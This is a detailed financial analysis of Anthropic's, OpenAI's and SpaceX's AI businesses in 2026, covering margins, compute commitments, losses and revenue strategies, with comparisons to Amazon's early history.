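Amazon kept 24 cents of each dollar of sales in 2003 after paying for goods and shipping. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and sells access to them, mostly to businesses, kept about 85 cents in the first half of 2026 after paying to serve its customers. It also spent more than half its revenue on research, and it has committed to paying its suppliers far more than WeWork ever committed to paying its landlords. The Anthropic figures come from the prospectus for its share sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, and from an amendment of 2 November that added the third quarter.

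### The first three quarters of 2026

Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Compute and infrastructure | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 4.73 | 132% | 3.4 | −1.67 |
| April to June | 11.56 | 144% | 5.6 | +0.97 |
| July to September | 16.96 | 47% | – | −0.57 |

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives revenue and operating results for the half-year and for the second and third quarters. The first-quarter figures are the half-year figures minus the second-quarter ones. The growth rates are from CNBC, as quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). The second-quarter compute bill is from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). The first-quarter compute bill is an estimate based on *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), which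 puts compute at 55% of revenue for the half-year.

In 2025 Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion. It spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue at the start of that year and 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. It had contracted for much of the capacity in advance, and revenue grew faster than compute spending. Amazon got the same advantage from its warehouses for four years, but Anthropic needed more capacity within months.

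In the third quarter Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which it said cost significantly more than its multi-year deals. It also recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, it would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The compute is the more important cause of the quarter's $567 million operating loss. A short-term price only 13% above the long-term one would account for the whole loss.

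Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out pay in shares and the donation charges, fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third. Those margins imply that adjusted costs rose by about 94 cents for each extra dollar of revenue in the third quarter, up from roughly 60 cents in the second. Unlike Amazon in 2001, Anthropic did not spread its costs over more sales that quarter, though one quarter is thin evidence of a trend.

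### What it costs to serve customers

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the half-year's cost of revenue at $2.4 billion and research spending at $9.7 billion. The other figures in the next table were calculated by subtraction, with small differences due to rounding.

| January to June 2026 | $ billion | Per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|---|
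| Revenue | 16.3 | 100 |
| Cost of revenue | −2.4 | −15 |
| Gross profit | 13.9 | 85 |
| Research and development | −9.7 | −60 |
| Marketing, partners' fees, administration and the rest | −4.9 | −30 |
| Operating loss | −0.7 | −4 |

Cost of revenue rose 135% in a year, so it must have been about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025, when revenue was $1.16 billion. Gross margin therefore rose from about 12% to 85% in twelve months. The 85% margin, which Palazzolo highlights in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, counters the view that AI developers sell answers for less than they cost, as MoviePass did with cinema tickets.

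Kahn describes the $9.7 billion as computing and infrastructure for research. That cannot be right if Zinner's figure is correct, because it puts all of Anthropic's compute at 55% of revenue, or only about $9.0 billion. The $9.7 billion is more likely the whole research budget, including salaries. Even so, at least $6.6 billion of compute was not included in the cost of revenue, nearly three times what Anthropic spent on serving customers.

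The margin therefore depends heavily on how Anthropic classifies its compute spending. Each $1 billion moved from research to cost of revenue would lower the half-year's gross margin by six percentage points. Free use of Claude also takes compute, which a developer can count as marketing instead of cost of revenue. If a tenth of the $6.6 billion went to free users, counting it as cost of revenue would lower the margin to about 81%.

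None of these adjustments brings the margin close to Amazon's. The third quarter could matter more, because its gross margin was at most about 70% if all $5.0 billion of short-term compute went to serving customers.

### Sales through Amazon and Google

Many businesses buy Claude through their existing account with a cloud provider, which collects the money and keeps a fee. These sales through Amazon and Google came to $2.16 billion in 2025, or 47% of Anthropic's revenue, up from 11% in 2023, according to Reuters' reporting on a September draft of its prospectus, relayed by 龙 in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. Reuters calculated that the two companies kept about $351 million, or 16 cents of each dollar.

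Anthropic is in roughly the position of the lamp seller on Amazon's marketplace. When a customer pays $100 through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and counts Amazon's $16 fee under sales, marketing and partner costs, so the fee doesn't reduce gross margin. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that the October prospectus kept this method. Anthropic justifies it by saying that it sets the price and provides the service, which makes it the principal in the sale under accounting rules. An agent would record only its own share.

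Reuters reported in June that OpenAI had told its investors and staff that the method inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. That is an exaggeration for 2025, when the method could have added at most the $351 million in fees, less than 8% of Anthropic's revenue. At the pace of the third quarter of 2026, the difference would be about $5 billion a year if partners still handled 47% of sales for the same fee, so the claim of billions would be correct. But that would still be less than 8% of revenue, so it cannot explain Anthropic's growth.

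On the same assumption, the fees came to about $1.2 billion in the first half of 2026. Recording them as a cost of revenue would cut the gross margin from 85% to about 78%. Recording only Anthropic's share of each sale would lower it to 84%, because revenue would shrink while the cost of serving customers stayed the same.

### Why the net loss reached $104 billion

Anthropic's net loss for the nine months to September was about 80 times its operating loss. The next table breaks down the net loss in billions of dollars. The nine-month charge on notes comes from the Associated Press article *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), and the third-quarter split is calculated by subtraction.

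| | First half | Third quarter | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Rise in the value of convertible notes and similar rights | 72.4 | about 22 | 94 |
| Other items | 7.7 | about 1 | about 9 |
| Net loss | 80.7 | 23.3 | 104 |

The same accounting applies here as in the coffee chain example, but on a much larger scale. Anthropic had issued notes that investors could exchange for shares, and the notes gained value as its valuation rose to $965 billion in May. Most of the "other items" in the first half came from a similar revaluation of agreements to buy more notes. Computing costs can account for no more than the $0.6 billion in the top row, though some early reports blamed them for the third-quarter loss.

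The charge still matters to shareholders because it measures how much the noteholders' claim on the company has gained in value, and the other owners have given up that share of the gain. It is also an estimate. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's accounts with Amazon's and found that their valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion, more than twelve times Anthropic's operating loss for the nine months. Once the notes become ordinary shares, Anthropic will stop revaluing them, and this part of the loss will disappear whether or not the business improves.

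### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

By 2 November Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure and spread over about two decades. At the end of 2025 it had $54.6 billion of compute and hosting commitments that it could not cancel. Reporters published several smaller totals in October because they counted different contracts. Kahn found at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases included. Tully counted $630 billion across seven contracts and said Anthropic must pay 70% of it whether or not it uses the capacity.

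Customers have promised very little in return. About 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and much of it came under contracts that let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. In 2025, two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of revenue. Kahn puts the work that customers had signed for but not yet received at about $10.8 billion in June, less than two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate. WeWork owed its landlords about 12 times what its customers had committed to pay. Anthropic's own commitments are more than 80 times its customers', though the two figures are a few months apart.

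Suppose a shop and an AI developer each expect $100 of revenue. The shop spends $76 of every $100 in sales on goods and shipping, as Amazon did in 2003, and orders less when it sells less. The developer has contracted for $48 of compute, based on the share of revenue Anthropic spent on compute in the second quarter, and owes that amount however much it sells.

| Actual revenue | Left for the shop | Left for the developer |
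|---|---|---|
| $150 | $36 | $102 |
| $100 | $24 | $52 |
| $70 | $17 | $22 |
| $40 | $10 | −$8 |

The developer does better than the shop unless sales fall by more than about a third, in which case it does much worse. The top row also assumes that the developer has spare capacity. Anthropic had none in the third quarter and paid extra for more.

Amazon's growth brought in cash because customers paid it before it paid its suppliers. Anthropic commits to paying for computing capacity before it has found the customers who will use it, and then waits for those customers to pay. At the end of 2025 customers owed it $909 million, about 41 days of that quarter's sales, and Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of that amount. Amazon could order fewer goods when growth slowed, but Anthropic would still owe money for capacity it had ordered when it expected to grow faster.

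One supplier does lend to Anthropic, but it charges interest. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes notes that cover the rent on chips from Broadcom, a chip company. The 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, so $100 of rent paid this way becomes a debt of $154 after five years. Amazon's suppliers charged it no explicit interest for waiting to be paid. Rent paid in notes also uses no cash until the notes fall due, so until then Anthropic's free cash flow will look better than if it paid the rent in cash.

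According to Associated Press, $70 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due within 12 months. Its third-quarter revenue works out to $68 billion a year, so without growth the payments would exceed its revenue. To hold compute at 48% of revenue, Anthropic would need about $146 billion over those 12 months, or growth of about a third every quarter. That is slower than the 47% growth of the third quarter but still very fast for a company of its size. The calculation is rough, because some of the $70 billion may buy equipment that lasts for years, and any further short-term compute would add to the total.

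### The reply: cash in hand and cheaper contracts

Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including an unused credit line, and has since raised $107 billion from its listing and a private share sale held alongside it. Together these would cover more than three years of payments at the coming year's rate, before counting any revenue. Amazon's euro bonds gave it the same kind of protection in 2001, on a much smaller scale.

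At the end of June, Anthropic still held $131.7 billion of the $141.1 billion it had raised. In the first half of the year, its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash and it spent $482 million on buildings and equipment, so its free cash flow was about $3.4 billion. On that measure, which Bezos preferred, Anthropic was doing better than Amazon did from 1999 to 2001. Some of the cash was probably interest on its savings, since the half-year accounts imply about $1.1 billion of income from outside the business.

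Anthropic's low spending on equipment will not last. It has mostly rented complete data centres, but under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct, it will buy some of the chips itself and install them in buildings that other companies run. Tully estimates that chips and other gear make up around 80% of a data centre's cost. As that spending grows, Anthropic will find it harder to generate free cash flow.

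Long contracts also make commercial sense, because without them a developer has to turn customers away or pay a premium for machines at short notice, as happened in the third quarter. Anthropic expects the new capacity to replace its expensive short-term compute. A developer with no long-term contracts would be safer in a slump, but in ordinary times it would have higher costs than rivals that had them. Some of Anthropic's contracts are also easy to leave, including those with SpaceX, which have a 90-day notice period.

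Customers have so far used their freedom to buy more. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September, meaning that customers of a year earlier were spending about nine times as much, even after subtracting those who had left. The number of customers who had spent at least $100,000 in a year rose from 950 to more than 11,900. This is strong evidence of demand but weaker evidence of loyalty, since a company that can multiply its use by nine in a year without a contract can also cut it quickly.

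Anthropic is trying to narrow the gap by offering large customers lower prices in return for multi-year contracts with fixed minimum spending. These contracts make its revenue more secure but reduce its margin, and Anthropic would need a very large number of them to match its commitments. Even if the $10.8 billion grew tenfold, it would cover only about an eighth of those commitments.

### The listing, and two ways to read the accounts

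Before the listing, investors had talked of a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Anthropic first proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share and settled on $83, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). It raised a record $81.3 billion in the public sale, more than SpaceX's $75 billion in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed just over $97 on 19 November, their first day of trading, 17% above the offer price, while American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

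Within a week the shares had slipped to about $82, and on 1 December they passed $110. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, attributes the recovery to Anthropic's inclusion in a major share index and to news that its models might have broken some quantum-encryption standards. A price that moves by a third in a week for such reasons is poor evidence about whether the company can pay its bills in 2030. At $83, Anthropic was valued at about 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, so investors were already counting on several more years of rapid growth.

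Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, gave a favourable reading of the prospectus two days after it appeared. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), he called the company profitable and said that it had spent very little money. He attributed the $80 billion half-year loss entirely to the effect of the rising share price on notes that were "already de facto converted". A later amendment showed an operating loss for the third quarter, but donation charges caused it, so his judgement of the underlying business still holds. He also thought that Anthropic would need even more compute than it had committed to.

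Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register, whom Tsai quotes, expected nearly a trillion dollars of commitments to consume cash very quickly for years. He added that Anthropic depends on competitors for much of its compute. Amazon and Google are its investors, suppliers, distributors and rivals. Anthropic warned that cloud providers can see its prices and terms, which might influence how they allocate scarce capacity.

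These readings conflict less than they seem to, because Mowshowitz is mostly describing the first half of 2026 and Vigliarolo the years after it. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, accepts both. He thinks Anthropic has become a real business and could be reliably profitable, but that one can't tell from its accounts whether it will grow fast enough to pay for the compute it has promised to buy. That growth depends on research Anthropic has yet to do, because more than 80% of its revenue comes from models no more than six months old.

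Pejic sees the spending itself as an advantage because he thinks more money leads almost directly to better models, and Anthropic can now raise money from the public while OpenAI cannot. This repeats the middle claim about Amazon, with access to capital in place of warehouses. Anthropic would have this advantage over OpenAI for as long as OpenAI stays private or struggles to raise money, but not over Google, which has its own chips, cloud and profits.

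Based on the prospectus, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's core plan is "closing the loop", in which its models do the research that improves the next models. He says Anthropic expects to lose to rivals if it fails. In the November amendment, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. This is the only case in which McCormick thought a developer might pull away from the rest. For this to justify its commitments, Anthropic would have to get there well before its competitors, which are working on the same thing.

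## OpenAI: losses larger than revenue and a search for further businesses

Anthropic came close to covering its running costs in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI spent about $2.35 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter. It also has far more users who pay nothing, so it has more reason than Anthropic to look for a second source of income like Amazon's cloud or advertising business.

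OpenAI is private and has published no accounts, so the public figures come from press reports. The best ones, for 2024 and 2025, are in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026), which took them from audited documents. *OpenAI spending hit $34bn last year ahead of planned IPO* (Financial Times) confirmed the main 2025 figures through people familiar with the matter.

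### The accounts for 2025

Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025, per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | 100 |
| Cost of revenue | −2.65 | −7.50 | −57 |
| Gross profit | 1.05 | 5.57 | 43 |
| Research and development | −7.81 | −19.18 | −147 |
| Sales and marketing | −1.11 | −5.73 | −44 |
| Administration | −0.91 | −1.57 | −12 |
| Operating loss | −8.78 | −20.92 | −160 |

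OpenAI's gross margin was positive and rising, but its research cost more than its entire revenue in both years.

In November 2025 Friar said that OpenAI had healthy margins and could break even if it wanted to (Smith, 2025, *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028*). Khosrowshahi and Neumann had made much the same claim for Uber and WeWork. OpenAI's accounts for 2025 don't support the claim very well. If the company had spent nothing on research and kept every customer, it would still have lost about $1.7 billion, because its other costs came to $14.8 billion. To break even, it would also have had to cut marketing by about 30%. That is conceivable, since marketing had grown fivefold in a year, but a developer that stopped research and advertised less would probably lose customers. Anthropic, by contrast, had about $9 billion left in the first half of 2026 after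 paying all its costs except research.

Of the $60.4 billion net loss, $41.6 billion came from a rise in the value of convertible interests and warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price). The same kind of charge dominates Anthropic's accounts. OpenAI assigned $21.8 billion of the net loss to other holders of interests in the business, leaving the $38.5 billion that most newspapers quoted. The operating loss of $20.9 billion never included the $41.6 billion charge, so TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) was wrong to suggest that without the charge the loss would be closer to $8 billion, and that this better reflected the underlying business.

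OpenAI's revenue beat its internal target of $10 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*), but its spending was also higher than forecast. Documents given to investors in the summer of 2025 forecast spending of about $22 billion for the year, Smith reported, but the audited figure was $34 billion. Some of the gap may be non-cash costs, such as pay in shares, which companies often leave out of the figures they show investors.

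### Where the money went

OpenAI paid Microsoft, one of its owners, $17.2 billion in 2025, half of everything it spent. It recorded $10.6 billion of this as research, which Zitron takes to be mostly the cost of training models, and $6.0 billion as cost of revenue. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* points out that the $6.0 billion was about 81% of OpenAI's total cost of revenue. If both payments were nearly all for compute, a little over a third of that compute spending went to serving users. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, assumes a similar share, 40%.

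About 9% of OpenAI's revenue came from two of its investors. SoftBank paid $867 million for its services and Microsoft paid $303 million. Sales to a company's own investors are weaker evidence of demand than sales to customers with no stake in it.

ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, about 50 million of whom subscribe. OpenAI has not published the cost of serving the rest, but two reported figures suggest that it records part of that cost outside cost of revenue. Sacra, which researches private companies, puts OpenAI's 2025 spending on inference at $8.4 billion. That is $0.9 billion more than the total cost of revenue in the audited accounts, so if both figures are right, some inference spending is recorded elsewhere. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported an adjusted gross margin of 33%, below both the target of 46% and the 43% implied by the accounts.

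Marketing is the obvious place to record the cost of free use, since a free service attracts paying customers. But Microsoft received only $527 million under that heading, so if marketing includes heavy spending on free users, most of that money must have gone to other suppliers of compute.

### The first three quarters of 2026

Amounts are again in billions of dollars.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Adjusted operating loss | Adjusted margin |
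|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 5.7 | – | – |
| April to June | 6.7 | 10.1 | −150% |
| July to September | 10.0 | 10.9 | −109% |

The first-quarter revenue figure comes from Sacra. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) collects the other figures from several newspapers. The Information first reported the $10 billion in third-quarter revenue, in *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, and Bloomberg got the figure from an unnamed source. The Wall Street Journal saw documents showing the losses and margins. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

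The adjusted loss excludes share-based pay, which was $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Journal's report. Including it brings the loss to $13.5 billion, which matches the full operating loss in the Financial Times, so share-based pay is probably the only large item missing from the adjusted figure. With it included, the margin was about minus 135%.

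OpenAI's margin improved from minus 150% to minus 109%, but its loss in dollars grew because adjusted costs rose from $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion, or by about $1.24 for each extra dollar of revenue. If that ratio held as revenue grew, the margin would keep improving towards about minus 24%, while the loss in dollars would grow every quarter. Anthropic's costs rose by 94 cents for each extra dollar of revenue in the same quarter, on a similar adjusted measure. Both ratios come from a single quarter, and OpenAI's could fall quickly if much of the new cost is for capacity that it hasn't filled yet.

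OpenAI ended September with run-rate revenue of about $50 billion, which is more than four times its quarterly revenue because sales grew during the quarter. Landymore (2026) writes in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that the $50 billion was $20 billion less than the figure OpenAI had given investors a month earlier.

### Forecasts of when the losses end

OpenAI has given investors several forecasts of how much cash it will use before it can cover its own costs. The total has grown, and the expected date has moved later.

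| When | Forecast | First profit or positive cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Before September 2025 | Losses of $44 billion, 2023 to 2028 | 2029 |
| Autumn 2025 | $115 billion of cash used through 2029 | 2029 or 2030 |
| Early 2026 | $111 billion more than that forecast, through 2030 | 2030 |
| July 2026 | $278 billion of negative free cash flow, 2026 to 2030 | – |

The oldest forecast appears in PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. It counts losses, while the later ones count cash, so the first two rows are only roughly comparable. Wong (2025) relayed the second forecast in *OpenAI says spending to rise to $115 billion through 2029*. The third comes from Muppidi and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Boosts Revenue Forecasts, Predicts $111 Billion More Cash Burn Through 2030*. It included $665 billion for training and running models. The Decoder's summary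 mislabelled that figure as cash burn, but it is spending before subtracting revenue.

Outsiders' estimates also varied. According to EMARKETER, Deutsche Bank expected in late 2025 that OpenAI would have about $143 billion of negative free cash flow between 2024 and 2029, and wrote that no start-up had operated with losses near that scale. At about the same time, HSBC calculated that OpenAI would still be $207 billion short in 2030, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's July forecast is larger than either, though it covers different years.

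In its latest forecast, from December, OpenAI expects to use $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had previously forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). The forecast from early 2026 was $25 billion for 2026 and $57 billion for 2027. The two-year total has therefore risen from $82 billion to $85 billion, and most of the extra spending in 2026 is money that OpenAI had planned to spend in 2027.

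The $40 billion forecast for 2027 depends on revenue tripling, from $35 billion to $105 billion. If revenue grows less, the forecast will be too low. In 2026 OpenAI will use about $1.29 of cash for each dollar of revenue. Amazon used 11 cents from 1999 to 2001, and Snap, the worst case in Tully's comparison, used 73 cents.

### Commitments, and a listing postponed to 2027

By November 2025 OpenAI had committed to $1.4 trillion of computing deals over eight years, Smith reported. Almost $100 billion of the total was for backup capacity in case of unforeseen demand. The deals included $250 billion with Microsoft and $38 billion with Amazon, and the Amazon figure had passed $100 billion by the time of Jassy's 2026 letter. Altman argued that having too little compute was a more likely and more serious risk than having too much.

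By June 2026 the figure in messages to investors was about $600 billion by 2030 (杨, 2026, *OpenAI财务数据*). The larger sum covers more years, so this doesn't show that OpenAI cancelled the difference. In July OpenAI expected to spend about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure by the end of 2030, according to a Financial Times report relayed in 中财网's *OpenAI算了笔惊人的账* (2026). It expected revenue of about $840 billion over the same period, with annual revenue growing tenfold to $350 billion in 2030. Compute and infrastructure would therefore use up all of this revenue, and investors or lenders would have to cover staff, marketing and other costs.

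OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 for a listing that autumn and then postponed it. It officially attributed the delay to public concern about the safety of fast-moving AI systems. Some investors said it postponed because managers feared the stock market would not accept the losses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported that there would be no listing before 2027.

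In the meantime OpenAI depends on private investors, who put in $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion. It has since sought a further $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had secured $11 billion by November, and in December it gave investors more time, Dina reported. OpenAI has no rating from the main credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. Two investors told the Financial Times that it might have to list at less than $1.25 trillion unless the mood improved.

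OpenAI had almost $25 billion in cash at the end of 2025 and isn't about to run out. If its investors have paid the $122 billion in full, it would enter 2028 with roughly $60 billion after using $85 billion in 2026 and 2027. The July presentation also projected that the money raised in March would last until 2028. The money serves the same purpose as Amazon's euro bonds, but Amazon had one bad year to get through, while OpenAI expects several more after the cash is gone.

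### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. Landymore recalls that Altman had once called the idea "unsettling" and a last resort. Anthropic mocked the change in its Super Bowl commercials. By August the advertisements were bringing in $1 billion a year. Amazon takes in that much from advertising in about five days, but it had sold advertisements for 13 years before the first year for which it published the revenue.

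The next table compares 1,000 searches on Amazon, where shoppers arrive ready to buy and a page costs almost nothing to send, with 1,000 questions from free users of a chatbot. All the figures are invented except the 61 cents a click from the lamp example. The assumptions are that one question in 20 is about something to buy, people click on 2% of the advertisements in both places, and the compute for each answer costs half a cent.

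| | 1,000 Amazon searches | 1,000 chatbot questions |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from people looking to buy | 1,000 | 50 |
| Clicks on advertisements | 20 | 1 |
| Advertising revenue | $12.20 | $0.61 |
| Running the advertising system | −$1.22 | −$0.06 |
| Compute for the answers | – | −$5.00 |
| Left | $10.98 | −$4.45 |

The advertisement itself is as profitable for OpenAI as for Amazon, since OpenAI would pay for the answer anyway and keeps 55 of the 61 cents. But Amazon's shops already covered the cost of their audience, while OpenAI's advertising revenue first has to cover the cost of serving the free users who see the advertisements.

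To cover the $5 of compute, the chatbot would need about nine clicks per 1,000 answers, or nearly one for every five questions about shopping. That is a high rate, but the assumptions behind it could easily be too harsh. Someone who has spent ten minutes describing a small, badly lit desk to a chatbot may be more likely to buy a lamp than someone who typed "desk lamp" into a search box, and a seller might pay much more than 61 cents to reach that person. Cheaper compute would help most, because at a twentieth of a cent per answer, one click per 1,000 answers would be enough.

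The real figures are crude, but they support the same conclusion. Sacra expects OpenAI to spend $14.1 billion on inference in 2026, for paying and free users together. Advertising revenue of $1 billion would cover 7% of that, and would come to about $1.20 a year for each weekly user who doesn't subscribe.

ChatGPT usually sends buyers to another company's shop, so its advertisers find it harder than Amazon's to tell what a click is worth. Advertisements can also put people off, and this risk is probably greater for a chatbot than for a shop, because people ask a chatbot for advice and trust it less if they suspect that somebody has paid for it.

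### Business customers

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in November that the company's sales to businesses had doubled in the third quarter and now made up more than half of revenue. On the simplest reading, those sales rose from about $2.5 billion to $5 billion, which would be three-quarters of OpenAI's revenue growth that quarter. No other candidate for a profitable second business is close to this size.

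Selling to companies is also the business that least resembles AWS. Companies buy the same models as everybody else, running on the same compute, so selling to them changes the mix of customers more than it adds a new product. The mix still affects margins. Altman said in 2025 that OpenAI was losing money on its Pro subscriptions, which charge a fixed monthly price however much people use them. A company that pays by use adds revenue whenever it adds costs, and OpenAI doesn't also have to serve 17 nonpaying users for each such customer. Anthropic's 85% gross margin, earned mostly from customers like these, is twice the margin in OpenAI's accounts for 2025.

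OpenAI's margin will depend partly on price, since it won some customers with what Bloomberg called aggressive price cuts. OpenAI's coding and work products have 20 million weekly users, according to Sacra.

### Purchases by agents

Smith reported in 2025 that OpenAI wanted to add shopping to ChatGPT. OpenAI could earn a commission from an agent that finds a product and pays for it, as Amazon earns a referral fee from outside sellers. The agent would also solve the measurement problem in advertising, because OpenAI would see the sale.

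The difficulty is that the commission would be small, because a shop that already has its own website and delivery would pay an agent much less than the 15% or so that sellers pay Amazon. At an assumed 2%, OpenAI would earn 80 cents on the $40 lamp, and would need $50 billion of purchases a year to earn $1 billion. If everything Uber's customers spent in 2025 had gone through an agent at that rate, the commission would have been $3.9 billion, less than a tenth of the cash OpenAI expects to use in 2026. If some shops paid higher commissions than others, OpenAI would also have an incentive to recommend their products over ones that suit the buyer better.

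### Devices

OpenAI is developing a consumer device with Jony Ive's design company, and its forecasts in early 2026 counted hardware among its newer sources of revenue. Each device OpenAI sells would cost money to make, so by itself the business would look more like Amazon's electronics shop, which had a gross margin of 14% in 2001, than like AWS. The device might still be worthwhile if people who own it are slower to leave ChatGPT.

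OpenAI's record with new products is mixed. In late 2025 it launched a web browser and Sora 2, a video app that Smith thought might be costing it millions of dollars a day. It shut Sora down in 2026, and its leaders said they would concentrate on developers and business users. Amazon made similar mistakes when it bought stakes in Kozmo.com and Living.com, but it could lose no more than it had invested, whereas a video app costs more to run as more people use it.

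### Renting out compute

Friar's comparison with AWS in March 2025 implied that OpenAI might one day sell computing as Amazon does. Amazon bought its machines, and in 2025 AWS kept about 35 cents of each dollar customers paid. OpenAI has mostly rented computing from cloud companies. Suppose a cloud company charges OpenAI $100 for capacity that costs $65 to provide. To earn the same 35% margin by renting it out, OpenAI would have to charge $154, but its customer could pay the cloud company $100 instead. If OpenAI got a 20% bulk discount and matched the cloud company's price, its margin would be only 20%.

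If OpenAI owned the data centres, it would not need a middleman, and the technology Friar wanted to keep in-house might be worth something to outsiders. But owning them would take more capital from investors who are already hesitating over $20 billion. Whether it owns or rents data centres, OpenAI needs all the compute it can get for its own models while compute is scarce, as Altman expects it to be. It would have a lot to spare only if demand for AI fell short of expectations, and other developers would probably then be trying to rent out spare capacity too.

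## SpaceX's AI business: a developer that rents out its computers

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, owns large data centres that its AI staff built for their own models, called Grok. Since May 2026 it has rented many of the chips in them to Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Grok. This is close to renting out idle machines, which is not how Amazon started its cloud business. In the third quarter, the rent helped SpaceX make its first profit as a public company.

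### How SpaceX came to own AI data centres

Musk founded the AI developer xAI in 2023, and it released the first Grok that November. xAI bought X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026. Because Musk controlled all three companies, SpaceX restated its earlier accounts as if they had always been one company. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026), part of the prospectus for its share sale, therefore includes the AI business's results from before SpaceX owned it.

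The main asset is Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI used the shell of an existing factory and had the first group of chips running in 122 days. It did the same in 91 days at Colossus II, which spans Memphis and Southaven, Mississippi. Total capacity reached about 1.0 gigawatt in March 2026 and 1.4 gigawatts in June.

The AI business had an operating loss of $1.6 billion in 2024, according to Benzinga, and $6.4 billion in 2025. Its revenue in 2025 was $3.2 billion, so it lost almost $2 for each dollar it took in, compared with $1.60 at OpenAI. It also spent $12.7 billion on buildings and equipment that year. SpaceX's profitable business, the Starlink satellite internet service, supported the AI work much as Amazon's shops had supported AWS. But Starlink's division earned $4.4 billion in 2025, less than the AI business lost. In June 2026 SpaceX raised $85.7 billion by selling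 shares and $25 billion by selling bonds.

Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* found that an early draft of the prospectus put the cost of the first two groups of chips at Colossus II at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. This suggested that Anthropic's rent could repay SpaceX's spending in under a month. The figure almost certainly covers construction but not the chips. Between July 2025 and June 2026 the AI business spent $33 billion on buildings and equipment while its capacity grew by one gigawatt, which is about $33 million per megawatt. Some of that money went into unfinished data centres, so the true cost is probably lower than $33 million per megawatt, but not as low as $2.7 million.

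### The contract with Anthropic

Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use about 325,000 Nvidia chips, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while SpaceX brought the chips into service. If the contract runs its full term, SpaceX will collect nearly $45 billion, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

But either company can leave on 90 days' notice. The version of the prospectus that Willison (2026) quoted on 20 May contained no minimum period, while the June amendment allows notice only after the first three months. Anthropic therefore committed to roughly six months, or about $7.5 billion at the full fee, a sixth of the headline amount. In August SpaceX reported $14.1 billion of "contracted sales" from all its compute agreements, which counts only the periods that cannot be cancelled.

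The short notice suits SpaceX too, because it can take the chips back if it needs them for Grok. SpaceX told investors that it had enough capacity for both.

### Rent and Grok in the accounts

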